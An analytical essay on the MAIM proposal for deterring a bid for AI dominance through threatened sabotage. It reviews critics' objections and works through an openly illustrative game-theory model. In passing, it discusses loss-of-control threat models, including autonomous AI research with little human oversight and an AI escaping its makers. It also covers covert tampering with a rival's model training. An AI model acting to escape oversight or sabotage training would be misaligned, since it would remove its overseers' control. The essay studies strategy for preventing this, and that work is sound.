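# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: would threats of sabotage deter a bid for AI dominance?

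## What the proposal says and how it differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) describes how rival great powers might keep one another from using artificial intelligence to dominate the world. Any state that raced ahead alone toward overwhelmingly powerful AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so the race would not be worth starting. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposed the idea in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google; Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Deterrence is one of three parts of their plan. The others are nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and competitiveness, which means strengthening a country's own economy, military and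 chip supply.

Whether the threat of sabotage would work as a deterrent depends on what governments can see of each other's AI projects, what they can sabotage, what they stand to gain and what they fear. Critics have challenged the proposal on nearly all of these points. Part of the disagreement comes from the proposal's name, which encourages comparison with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

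### From superintelligence to sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Such AI would be far more capable than artificial general intelligence, a looser term that usually means AI able to do the intellectual work of an ordinary person. A superintelligence would outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, running companies and building better AI.

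Suppose one state has such a system and its rivals do not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* bases the case for sabotage on two possible outcomes, that the state keeps control of the system or that it loses control. A state that keeps control can use the system for military research. Hendrycks gives some examples in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), including AI that makes the oceans transparent, so that a navy can find every nuclear submarine, and a missile defense good enough to stop whatever the other side has left after a first strike. Either would give the state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no adversary, even a nuclear-armed one, could seriously resist. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that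 the speed at which such a state could invent and field new weapons matters more than any particular weapon. In their view, promises of good behavior would not help much, and Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its system was for peaceful use.

If the state loses control of its AI, its rivals are still in danger, and so are its allies. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, whether or not it expects the state to keep control.

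On this account, an intelligence recursion turns a small lead into a large one. Hendrycks and Khoja define a recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development, distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D." Many AI systems design their successors, which then design theirs, with little human oversight. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he guessed OpenAI had about 200 researchers, and that an AI that could do research well would let the company run 100,000 world-class AI researchers around the clock, at 100 times human speed. A rival only a few months behind when a recursion began might never catch up, so the proposal treats starting one as the main example of a bid for dominance.

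The argument also depends on AI projects being fragile, because rivals need the means to sabotage them as well as a motive. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacenters too large and too hot to hide easily underground, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. In the last step of the argument, the leading state knows all this, expects to lose its project if it bids for dominance, and so does not try.

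Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reduces the reasoning to three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival: China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence; China will therefore attack American AI projects; and the United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war. Delaney notes that the roles could be reversed, and that Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason than China to use sabotage.

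### The escalation ladder and the upkeep of the standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues sketch an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly harsh responses to a rival's AI project. The first step is espionage to learn what the project is doing and where. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with a model's training so that the model turns out worse than it should, perhaps without its developers knowing why. The third is overt cyberattacks, for instance on a datacenter's cooling or the power plant that supplies it. The fourth is physical strikes on datacenters, and the last is wider hostilities that reach beyond AI. Every step from covert sabotage upward is a maiming attack, the proposal's term for an attack meant to disable or delay a rival's AI project.

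Hendrycks expects the milder steps on the ladder to be enough. He told Frazier and colleagues that missile strikes would be "pretty needless" when an attacker could knock out the power instead. Delaney's ladder is harsher and includes frequent assassinations of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes, and high-altitude nuclear detonations whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across a continent. He thinks China is much less likely to use the harsher options. In a question-and-answer appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They say the ladder is meant to make attacks rarer, because a leading state that suffers a mild first attack learns that its rival is serious and can still stop.

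The standoff could easily go wrong if left alone, so much of the deterrence part of the plan is about maintaining it. Under the plan, states should make the steps of escalation clear to one another beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a datacenter for the start of a general war. They should also build large datacenters far from cities. This borrows from the nuclear practice of "city avoidance", in which planners aimed at military bases and spared population centers. There is also a practical reason for the distance, since an attack on a power plant that serves both a datacenter and a city would cut off the city's power.

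Under MAIM, states should also agree to leave their AI datacenters vulnerable to sabotage. This is the least intuitive measure, because governments normally protect valuable facilities. But a datacenter that nobody can sabotage is a provocation, since it takes away a rival's only way to stop a recursion without going to war. Hendrycks applied the same reasoning to computer security when he spoke to Frazier and colleagues. He said that laboratories trying to shut out Chinese intelligence completely would need many years, lose much of their workforce and make the standoff less stable.

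The proposal also calls for transparency and inspection, because a government that relies on spies alone may mistake an ordinary commercial service for a recursion, or miss a real one. Hendrycks cited the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed mutual inspection from the air, and Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on the location of hardware and AI-assisted inspections of datacenters. They think states will not rush into verification without a strong cause, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one. Under the proposal, governments would also keep advanced AI chips away from rogue actors, because threats restrain only those who weigh costs against gains, and a terrorist group with a large stock of chips may not do so.

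Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to go on for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can better verify. Hendrycks left open the possibility of superintelligence much later, if several states pursued it together and clearly shared the benefits. Deterring states for some years is easier than deterring them indefinitely, but Delaney doubts that deterrence would last even that long without sound verification, because each side would have a reason to break out in secret before the other did.

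### A forecast and a recommendation

The March 2025 paper combines two claims. The descriptive claim is that MAIM is already the default, because AI projects are easy to sabotage and great powers would have reason to do it. The normative claim is that states should preserve this condition and make it more stable. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. For example, someone might expect China to attack American datacenters but think the United States should prepare to defend them. Someone else might want a stable standoff but doubt that one will form.

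Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that they could not tell whether the paper was defending a descriptive claim or a normative one. Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, conceded in a comment on their article that this "could have been clearer in the paper." He keeps both claims. The descriptive claim is that the present has features he calls "fortunate": AI development needs a great deal of computing power in few places, and states are able to watch it and cripple it. The normative claim is that states should work to keep projects mutually vulnerable as technology changes, for example by keeping their computing centralized even when they no longer have to.

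The descriptive claim is true in part, since datacenters are already open to attack. MAIM also requires governments to see the matter in a particular way, and in March 2025 Hendrycks did not claim that they did. He told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, and that China was probably not yet paying attention to the idea. Eighteen months later, Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* still described the two powers rushing forward, with Donald Trump declaring that "Whoever wins AI wins" and Beijing unable to slow down while it was slightly behind. This suggests that fear of sabotage was not yet guiding either government, but it does not refute MAIM, which is meant to stop a bid for dominance and not AI progress in general.

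Delaney has estimated the probability of the descriptive claim. He gives about 70 percent to the premise that China will expect disempowerment, 60 percent to the premise that it will then attack, and 60 percent to the premise that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give a roughly 25 percent chance that threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months. The figures are one analyst's judgment, and the last two depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. The 25 percent also includes cases in which China attacks, which would mean that deterrence had failed in part.

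### Deterrence in ordinary terms

Deterrence discourages an action by changing what the other side expects to follow from it. It takes two main forms. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail, as when a thief leaves a bicycle alone because the lock would take too long to cut. Deterrence by punishment lets the action succeed but adds a penalty that outweighs the gain. A driver who parks illegally gets the parking space, but the fine makes it not worth taking.

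A threat deters only if it is credible, meaning that whoever makes it would still want to carry it out when the time came. If parents driving to the seaside threaten to turn the car around because their children are quarrelling, the threat is weak because the parents would lose their own holiday. A threat to take away a toy for an hour is much smaller but more credible.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. When everyone drives on the right, for example, no driver does better by moving to the left. In the equilibrium that MAIM's defenders hope for, the leader does not bid for dominance because the rival would sabotage the bid, and the rival has no bid to sabotage. Successful deterrence would therefore leave no attacks to observe, and peace between AI powers would look the same whether the threat was working or nobody had thought of making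 a bid.

Strategists often describe arms races with two games, and Kluth applies both to AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side would rather both paused than both raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race. The worst outcome for either side is to pause while the other races. In Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses, but a crash is worse for both than losing. MAIM tries to change the Prisoner's Dilemma so that a state that races while its rival pauses ends up with a wrecked project instead of dominance. The danger is that a confrontation over the sabotage then becomes a game of Chicken, in which the crash is war.

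### What made nuclear deterrence work

Mutual assured destruction is deterrence by punishment on the largest scale. Each nuclear power has enough well-protected weapons that some would survive a surprise attack and destroy the attacker in return. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike, and submarines and mobile launchers exist largely to guarantee it. As long as both sides have this ability, neither can gain by striking first. In 1953 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the first atomic bombs, compared the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. But deliberately starting a nuclear exchange would be suicidal, so a threat to do it is hard to believe. In Kluth's retelling, the economist Thomas Schelling pictured two enemies in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to strike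 a match, but either can behave in a way that makes a fire more likely. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable and ask whether MAIM has them. They judge that it lacks four and consider the other three uncertain. Some of their points build on earlier work by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, whose criticism of MAIM drew a reply from its defenders.

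| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Present in MAIM? | Reason given by Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line, since a launch is unmistakable | No | AI advances gradually, so a leader can move forward in slices too thin to provoke a response |
| Attacks visible in time to react | No | Hidden or dispersed computing could conceal a project, and outsiders may misjudge how dangerous even an open one is |
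| Clear attribution of attacks | No | AI could imitate another country's code and methods, or attack with no clear operator |
| Means of retaliation that survive a first strike | Uncertain | Nobody knows what defenses a future AI attack could break |
| Retaliation that almost surely succeeds | Uncertain | A cyberattack may not stop development, and the target can rebuild datacenters or move training elsewhere |
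| Weapons that stay under control | Uncertain | A warhead is inert, while an advanced AI system might escape its makers |
| Mutual understanding of the whole arrangement | No | Governments do not yet operate on MAIM's principles |

### Preemption instead of retaliation

Hendrycks and Khoja answered in September 2025 that this comparison holds MAIM to the wrong standard, because MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on preemption. Under MAIM, a state disables a project that it regards as an imminent threat, before any attack has taken place. They compare this to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program, which was not a response to an Iranian nuclear attack. They add that MAD has lasted even though reality often strained its assumptions.

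The reply resolves the objection about surviving a first strike. A state that acts beforehand doesn't need forces that can survive an AI-enabled attack. It only needs to act while its means of sabotage still work, so the issue is its timing rather than the durability of its weapons.

It also answers most of the table's objection about attribution, which is that a victim would not know whom to punish. MAIM does not require anyone to punish an AI attack, and the leader loses its project whether or not it learns who sabotaged it. Anonymity may even strengthen the threat, since a leader that cannot identify the saboteur has trouble retaliating. But it creates a problem that Hendrycks and Khoja do not address, because they also want early, mild sabotage to warn the leader that it has gone too far. A leader that mistakes sabotage for a software fault gets no warning, and one that cannot identify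 the saboteur has nobody to negotiate with.

Critics had some reason to read MAIM as retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote of a "retaliatory response" in their conclusion, and the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the dynamic "mirrors" MAD, where fear of retaliation prevents a first strike. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he had chosen the acronym largely as an allusion to MAD and that there were "many differences." When the September essay by Hendrycks and Khoja came out, Khoja recommended it, saying it "perhaps does a better job" than the original of arguing for deterrence. The September essay does state the position better, so it is the fairer one to test.

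The other five objections still apply to preemption, and some of them are stronger. A retaliating state responds to an event that nobody can overlook, but a preempting state must judge from spies and satellites that an event is about to happen. It therefore depends more on seeing what its rival is doing and on having some idea of where the red line lies. Hendrycks and Khoja argue separately that a recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can tolerate ambiguity.

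The chance of success also matters more for sabotage than for nuclear retaliation. Punishment can deter even at modest odds if the penalty is severe enough. A ten percent chance of losing its cities gives a state a strong reason to keep the peace. A maiming attack works mainly by denial. If it fails, the leader gets what it wanted, so a leader that expects it to fail has little reason to hold back unless it also fears the war that might follow. Wildeford and Delaney also conclude that a rival that doubts its own sabotage would work could not credibly threaten it.

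Loss of control is an unusual item on the list because both sides agree on the danger and it partly favors MAIM, since rivals have one more reason to stop a project that its makers might lose control of. It is still a real difference from nuclear weapons. States can keep warheads in silos for decades without using them, but nobody can be sure that they could do the same with a very capable AI system.

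On mutual understanding, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology routinely, that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones, and that norms follow strategic realities. They point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. The comparison is partly fair, but in August 1945 the world learned what an atomic bomb could do, years before MAD took shape. Under MAIM, governments would have to understand the danger of superintelligence, and believe that their rivals understand it too, before anyone has built one.

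## The conditions for deterrence, written as a game

Even governments that fully understood the danger of superintelligence would need several other things to be true before a threat of sabotage could hold a rival back. David Abecassis listed them in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which appeared five weeks after the proposal. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants governments to build the means to halt advanced AI development. Abecassis drew on general studies of deterrence and arrived at seven conditions:

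1. The target of the threat cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The target believes that it has the ability to carry out the threat.
5. The target believes that it has the will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target would gain from the action.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

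MIRI illustrates these terms with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China is the target, and the unwanted action is a large-scale attack on the island. The red line is the start of such an attack, although the United States keeps its policy deliberately vague. The threat is possible military intervention and severe economic damage. An invasion fleet is hard to miss, so the monitoring condition is easy to meet, and most of the argument is about whether the United States would be willing to carry out its threat.

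Abecassis judged that MAIM does badly on the red line and that sabotage would probably only delay a project. He thought delay alone was too small a loss to outweigh the prospect of world dominance, so the threat would have to include wider harm, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. In practice, though, strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another, which a checklist of pass-or-fail conditions doesn't capture. A rival with poor intelligence might still deter if its threat were frightening enough. Putting numbers on the conditions helps show how much strength on one is needed to offset a given weakness on another.

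### The baseline game

Nobody seems to have published a formal model of MAIM. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, called thinking about a world of mutual sabotage threats "nascent", and the models published since then address related problems. The closest is in Root's (2026) RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which treats the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that tries to signal that it would not abuse a decisive strategic advantage, while a second state decides whether to start a preventive conflict. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, mention the MAIM proposal as one outline of how the two powers might sustain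 cooperation, but the firms in their model choose only how fast to develop AI and cannot attack each other.

The game below is therefore an illustration with made-up numbers, not a published result. Its two players are the leader and the rival.

The leader chooses whether to hold back or race. Racing means making a bid for dominance, for instance by starting an intelligence recursion, while holding back is compatible with ordinary AI development. If the leader holds back, both states get 0. If it races, it spends resources on the project, and the rival may or may not notice in time. A rival that notices chooses whether to attempt sabotage. An attempt also takes resources, may fail, and may start a war whether or not it fails. If the project survives, the leader wins a prize and the rival suffers a loss. If sabotage stops the project, neither happens, but both states still bear the resources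 they have spent and any damage from war.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| d | Chance that the rival detects the bid in time to act | 0.8 |
| s | Chance that an attempt at sabotage succeeds | 0.7 |
| w | Chance that an attempt at sabotage leads to war | 0.12 |
| V | Leader's prize if its bid succeeds | 100 |
| L | Rival's loss if the leader's bid succeeds | 100 |
| W | Cost of war to each state | 500 |
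| k | Leader's cost of racing | 5 |
| c | Rival's cost of attempting sabotage | 5 |

The payoffs are in arbitrary units, so only their ratios matter. War is five times as bad for each state as the other side's dominance, which is meant to represent a very bad war that does not destroy the country.

The definition of d counts only detection that comes "in time". Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state that reaches superintelligence before the attack arrives can prevent the attack.

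The game leaves out a lot. The rival never mistakes an ordinary project for a bid, although real intelligence agencies might. The chance of war is fixed, although in reality it would depend on how the leader responded. A leader can also win the prize even if war breaks out, but a real war might well destroy the project.

Each condition on the checklist has a place in the game. The three about red lines and monitoring affect d, since a rival cannot detect a crossing that it cannot see or define. The rival's ability to carry out the threat is s. Its will to do so depends on whether it would gain from sabotage after detecting a bid. The size of the threatened loss depends on what the leader can expect from racing. The game assumes responsiveness, because each state picks the option with the higher expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by how likely they are.

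### How likely war has to be

Consider the leader first, and suppose it is sure that the rival will attempt sabotage whenever it detects a bid. Sabotage then stops the project with probability d times s, written ds, which is 0.8 × 0.7 or 56 percent. The project survives with probability 1 − ds, or 44 percent, so the leader can expect (1 − ds)V, or 44, from the prize. Against this it must set the cost of racing, k, and the expected cost of war. War comes only if the rival detects the bid and its attempt leads to war, so its expected cost is dwW. The leader does better by holding back if

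(1 − ds)V < k + dwW.

This is the deterrence condition. With the table's values for everything except w, it becomes 44 < 5 + 400w, which is true when w is above 9.75 percent.

Now suppose the leader has raced anyway and the rival has found out. If the rival does nothing, it loses L for certain. If it attempts sabotage, it loses L only when the attempt fails, so the attempt saves it sL on average. It pays c for the attempt and wW for the risk of war. The rival will carry out its threat if

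sL > c + wW.

This is the credibility condition. In numbers, it is 70 > 5 + 500w, which is true when w is below 13 percent. The chance of detection does not affect it, because the rival makes this decision only after detecting the bid.

Wildeford and Delaney state much the same two requirements in words, that the rival must prefer risking a war to being dominated and that the leader must prefer conceding to fighting a war. These requirements correspond to the last two of Delaney's three premises, that China will attack and that the United States will back down. In the inequalities, a higher risk of war makes racing less attractive to the leader but also makes sabotage less attractive to the rival, so deterrence works only if the risk is high enough to deter the leader and still low enough for the rival to accept.

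| Chance that sabotage leads to war | What the leader does | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 9.75% | Races | Sabotages the project if it detects it |
| Between 9.75% and 13% | Holds back | Would sabotage a bid, but sees none |
| Above 13% | Races | Leaves the project alone |

In the bottom row, the leader races even though a confrontation would be more dangerous, because it knows the rival is too frightened to act. It can therefore expect the full prize less its costs, or 95.

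The baseline sets w at 12 percent, inside the range. A leader that races can then expect 44 − 5 − 48, or −9, so it holds back. A rival that has detected a bid can expect −95 from sabotage and −100 from doing nothing, so it would act. Neither margin is large, and the range is narrow. Either government would find it hard to tell whether the true chance of war was 8, 12 or 15 percent.

A higher cost of war would not usefully widen the range for w. If war cost 5,000 instead of 500, the range would run from just under 1 percent to 1.3 percent. Each state cares about the expected cost of war from one attempt at sabotage, which is w times W, and this product has to lie between 48.75 and 65 whatever the value of W.

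The leader in this game cares only about the average outcome, but MIRI notes that real states often care about risk too. A cautious government might decline a gamble that looks favorable on average, especially if losing meant a ruined investment or a war. Abecassis counts this as a point in MAIM's favor. In the game, a cautious leader treats war as a loss greater than the stated 500, which makes it easier to deter. At a 12 percent chance of war, the threat deters any leader that counts war as a loss of more than about 406. But the rival would suffer the same war, and it will not attempt sabotage if it counts war as a loss of more than about 542. Caution therefore strengthens deterrence when the leader is more cautious than the rival, and weakens it when the rival is more cautious.

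Abecassis also suggests that a government that thinks it is facing a historic crisis may accept risks it would normally refuse. It may let private companies press ahead because it fears that any interference would spoil its chance of winning.

### How good detection and sabotage have to be

A workable range of war risk does not always exist. To find out when it does, set k and c aside, since they are small. The deterrence condition then requires wW to be more than (1 − ds)V/d, and the credibility condition requires it to be less than sL. Both can be true only if (1 − ds)V/d is less than sL. Multiplying by d and rearranging gives

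ds > V/(V + L).

When the leader's prize and the rival's loss are equal, the right-hand side is one half, so detection and sabotage together must stop more than half of all bids. Otherwise, no level of war risk can make the threat both frightening and believable. Including k and c lowers the threshold to 49.5 percent, and the baseline value of ds is above it, at 56 percent.

The war is equally bad for both states, so the rival will run a greater risk of war than the leader only if it has more at stake in the attack. The leader's stake is the part of the prize it can still win despite sabotage, and the rival's is the part of the loss that sabotage averts. If sabotage stops fewer than half of all bids, the leader has more at stake and will run the greater risk, which is why the threshold is one half.

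Barnett and Scher reached a similar view without a model. They expect a standoff based on sabotage to stay stable only if states can see much of each other's AI projects and have good means of disrupting them. They think both conditions probably hold today, when frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

The threshold does not depend on how much harm a war would do, as long as it would hurt both sides equally. It falls to one third if war would hurt the leader twice as much as the rival, and rises to two thirds if war would hurt the rival twice as much as the leader. Unequal stakes also change the threshold, so a rival that would lose twice what the leader would gain needs to stop only a third of bids.

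If there is no risk of war, the rival has to rely on denial. With w at zero, the deterrence condition becomes (1 − ds)V < k, or 100 − 100ds < 5, so the rival must stop more than 95 percent of bids. In the baseline it misses one bid in five, so it would stop only 80 percent even if every attempt at sabotage succeeded. The threshold is high because a leader that stakes 5 to win 100 needs only a small chance of success to make the bid worthwhile. If the project cost 30 instead, the rival would need to stop more than 70 percent.

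Denial still accounts for more than half of the reduction in what the leader can expect from racing. Without any threat, the leader could expect 95. The prospect of sabotage alone lowers that to 39, and the risk of war lowers it by another 48, to −9, which makes racing a losing choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise describes MAIM as relying on both denial and punishment. MIRI considers punishment the more dangerous kind of threat, since strategists usually regard denial as more stable and less likely to escalate. On these numbers, though, a rival could not deter the leader by denial alone.

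### If stopping costs as much as being sabotaged

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raised what may be the most direct objection to MAIM. They wrote that halting its own AI development would carry "essentially the same costs" for a state "as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because it loses the program in both cases. A state that expects to lose its program either way might as well keep going and hope the attack fails.

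The objection is correct if the program is all the leader can lose to sabotage. In the game, this means k and w are both zero. A leader that races then gets 0 if the rival stops its project, the same as if it had held back, and 100 if the project survives. Racing is therefore the better choice unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Even with a small cost of racing, the rival must still stop 95 percent of bids to deter the leader.

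Two things could make being sabotaged worse than stopping. One is the risk of war, which adds the harm needed for deterrence in the baseline. This would hardly reassure Rehman and colleagues, because it means the threat deters only by creating a risk of war.

MAIM would also require a state to give up less than the objection assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the threat to especially risky activities such as a recursion, so a state that complied could go on building and selling ordinary AI. A maiming attack might well take that away too, since the same datacenters could serve both purposes. Suppose that holding back preserves an ordinary AI industry worth 20, and that successful sabotage destroys it. The leader now has something to lose besides the bid, and a 56 percent chance of losing it means an average loss of 11.2. The lowest risk of war that deters the leader falls from 9.75 percent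 to just under 7 percent, and denial alone would work if the rival could stop about 79 percent of bids instead of 95 percent. These conditions are still demanding, but the change suggests that a narrow red line, which leaves the leader with a valuable industry, helps deterrence more than a demand to stop AI development altogether.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue instead that MAIM does not have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. They consider a state determined to build it whatever it takes. Other states could still respond with escalating interventions that showed how seriously they took the matter. The racing state would have a reason to avoid the methods that drew the worst threats, and it would have to spend money on protection that could have gone to research. If it refused to negotiate and fortified its projects, its rivals would at least know its intentions and could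 decide what to do next.

The game supports this reply's point about changing methods by showing that a threat too weak to make a state hold back can still make it choose a less alarming route. Suppose the chance of war is only 8 percent. Racing is then worth 7 to the leader, which is still better than holding back but much less than the 95 it would be worth with no threat. Suppose also that the leader has a slower route to advanced AI, worth 20, which involves no recursion and which the rival would tolerate. The leader would race if there were no threat, but under the threat it takes the slower route, because 20 is more than 7.

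But this depends on the rival being willing to tolerate the slower route. If that route leads to the same dominance a few years later, the rival has as much reason to attack it, and the leader gains nothing by switching. Spending on protection makes the leader's project more expensive, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but it also makes sabotage less likely to succeed, which weakens the threat and which the reply doesn't mention.

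The reply also sets a lower standard than deterrence, because a state that races more slowly and at greater expense toward the same goal has not given up its bid. Hendrycks and Khoja do add that they don't believe a state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it anticipated the response they describe. This restates the original claim, which is true if the expected response is harmful enough to satisfy the deterrence condition and the rival is willing to carry it out.

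### When both states can race

In the game so far, only one state could make a bid. But MAIM is meant to be mutual, and MIRI argues that states will be most strongly motivated to pursue superintelligence if they believe a rival might get there first. In a two-sided version of the game, both states choose at the same time whether to hold back or race, and each tries to sabotage any bid it detects. If both projects survive, each state has an even chance of finishing first. There can be only one war, and it lowers each state's payoff by 500, whichever sabotage attempt starts it. Everything else stays the same.

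The table gives one state's expected payoff for each combination of choices, at the baseline risk of war and at a slightly lower one. The other state's payoffs are the mirror image.

| This state's choice | Other state's choice | Payoff if w = 12% | Payoff if w = 10.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Hold back | −9 | −3 |
| Hold back | Race | −96 | −90 |
| Race | Race | −100.4 | −89.5 |

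At 12 percent, holding back is the better choice whatever the other state does, but its advantage is smaller when the other state races. Racing lowers a state's payoff by 9 if the other holds back and by only 4.4 if the other races. The difference comes from the risk of war. A state that faces a racing rival will attempt sabotage anyway, so it already risks war. If it races too, it gives its rival a reason to attack, but the two can have only one war, so this second risk adds less than it would by itself.

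At 10.5 percent, each state still prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, but if it expects the other to race, it prefers, by half a point, to race as well. The game then has two equilibria, one in which both states hold back and get 0, and one in which both race, both attempt sabotage, and each can expect to lose about 90.

Game theorists call this structure a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* describes building nuclear weapons as a Prisoner's Dilemma but using them as closer to a Stag Hunt, because each side would rather refrain as long as it is confident that the other will. Peace in a Stag Hunt requires trust but no sacrifice from either side. The game between the two states is a Stag Hunt when the risk of war is between 9.75 and about 10.7 percent. From there up to 13 percent, restraint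 no longer depends on trust. Above 13 percent, the threats stop being credible.

Fear of being dominated makes the problem worse when both states can race. Suppose each state would lose 150 if the other won, while its own prize stays at 100. If only one state could race, this fear would help deterrence, because the rival would have more reason to carry out its threat of sabotage and would accept a risk of war of up to 20 percent. If both can race, a state at the baseline risk of 12 percent can expect −118 if it holds back while the other races and −117.6 if it races too. This small difference creates a second, warlike equilibrium, in which both states keep racing because each expects the other to.

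### Whether MAIM has an equilibrium

Another objection, which circulated online within days of the proposal, is that MAIM cannot be stable because it has no Nash equilibrium, the formal name for the ordinary kind of equilibrium. According to this argument, the prize of superintelligence is so large, perhaps even infinite, that states will always be tempted to race or attack, despite any threat of sabotage.

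This is mistaken as a statement about game theory. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and strategies, and finite payoffs, has at least one equilibrium. Sometimes the equilibrium is mixed, meaning that players choose at random with fixed probabilities. That might happen if, for example, the rival had to decide on sabotage without knowing whether the leader was making a bid. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* notes, and in it both players defect. If the temptation to race did overwhelm everything else, a race would be the equilibrium.

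At every level of war risk, the baseline game has an equilibrium in which neither side chooses at random. Below 9.75 percent, the leader races and the rival attempts sabotage. Between 9.75 and 13 percent, the leader holds back. Above 13 percent, the leader races and the rival does not attempt sabotage.

There is also a peaceful Nash equilibrium above 13 percent. If the leader believes the threat, it holds back and the rival never has to carry the threat out, so neither gains by changing its own strategy alone. But the threat is a bluff, because a rival that actually faced a bid would prefer to do nothing. Game theorists exclude such bluffs by requiring that each player's strategy still be the best one at every later point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. They call an equilibrium that passes this test subgame perfect. The credibility condition applies the same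 test to the rival's threat. Nash equilibrium alone is too weak a test for MAIM because it allows deterrence to rest on a bluff.

The worry about an enormous prize is still serious. If V and L were each 1,000 instead of 100, and war still cost 500, even the certainty of war would not deter the leader in the baseline game. It could expect 440 from the prize, while the expected cost of a four-in-five chance of war, plus the cost of the project, would be only 405. The game would have an equilibrium, but the leader would race in it. So the useful question about MAIM is whether there is a peaceful equilibrium that does not depend on a bluff and, if there is also a warlike one, which of the two the states would expect each other to follow.

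## Whether a rival can see the project in time and knows where the line is

The baseline game sets d, the rival's chance of detecting a bid in time, at 80 percent. In practice, the rival has to see the activity, judge how dangerous it is, and know at what point it will act, all early enough for an attack to arrive before the project is finished. A government can be good at one of these and poor at another. It might know from satellite photographs how many datacenters another country has and roughly how much power they draw, but not what is running inside them.

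Because the rival needs all three, a small chance of failing at each can add up to a large chance of missing a bid. At the baseline risk of war, the threat of sabotage deters the leader only if the rival catches more than about 73 percent of bids. If a rival got each one right nine times out of ten, independently, it would catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, and the leader would do very slightly better by racing.

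### Seeing the activity and judging its danger

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold made the most detailed case that rivals will see too little. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold thinks the proposal relies too heavily on computing power, chips and datacenters, which outsiders can count. Progress also comes from new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning more from less data, which satellites can't photograph. His example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending far less than American companies spent on their leading models. The model surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, as well as many American developers.

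This episode is better evidence about whether rivals can judge a project's danger than about whether they can detect it. DeepSeek was not a secret project, but outsiders misjudged how far it could get with its hardware. It was also catching up with models that American companies had already built, so the surprise did not put the United States behind. A similar surprise from the state in the lead would be worse, because its rivals would have no comparable model to show them what was possible.

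Arnold also expects China to see American projects more clearly than the United States sees Chinese ones. American laboratories have lax security, while leading Chinese firms have close ties to a government that faces few limits on counterintelligence at home. But Chinese firms increasingly release their models openly, which lets anyone examine them. If China would catch 85 percent of American bids and the United States only 65 percent of Chinese ones, with the other baseline numbers unchanged, the threat would deter the United States but not China.

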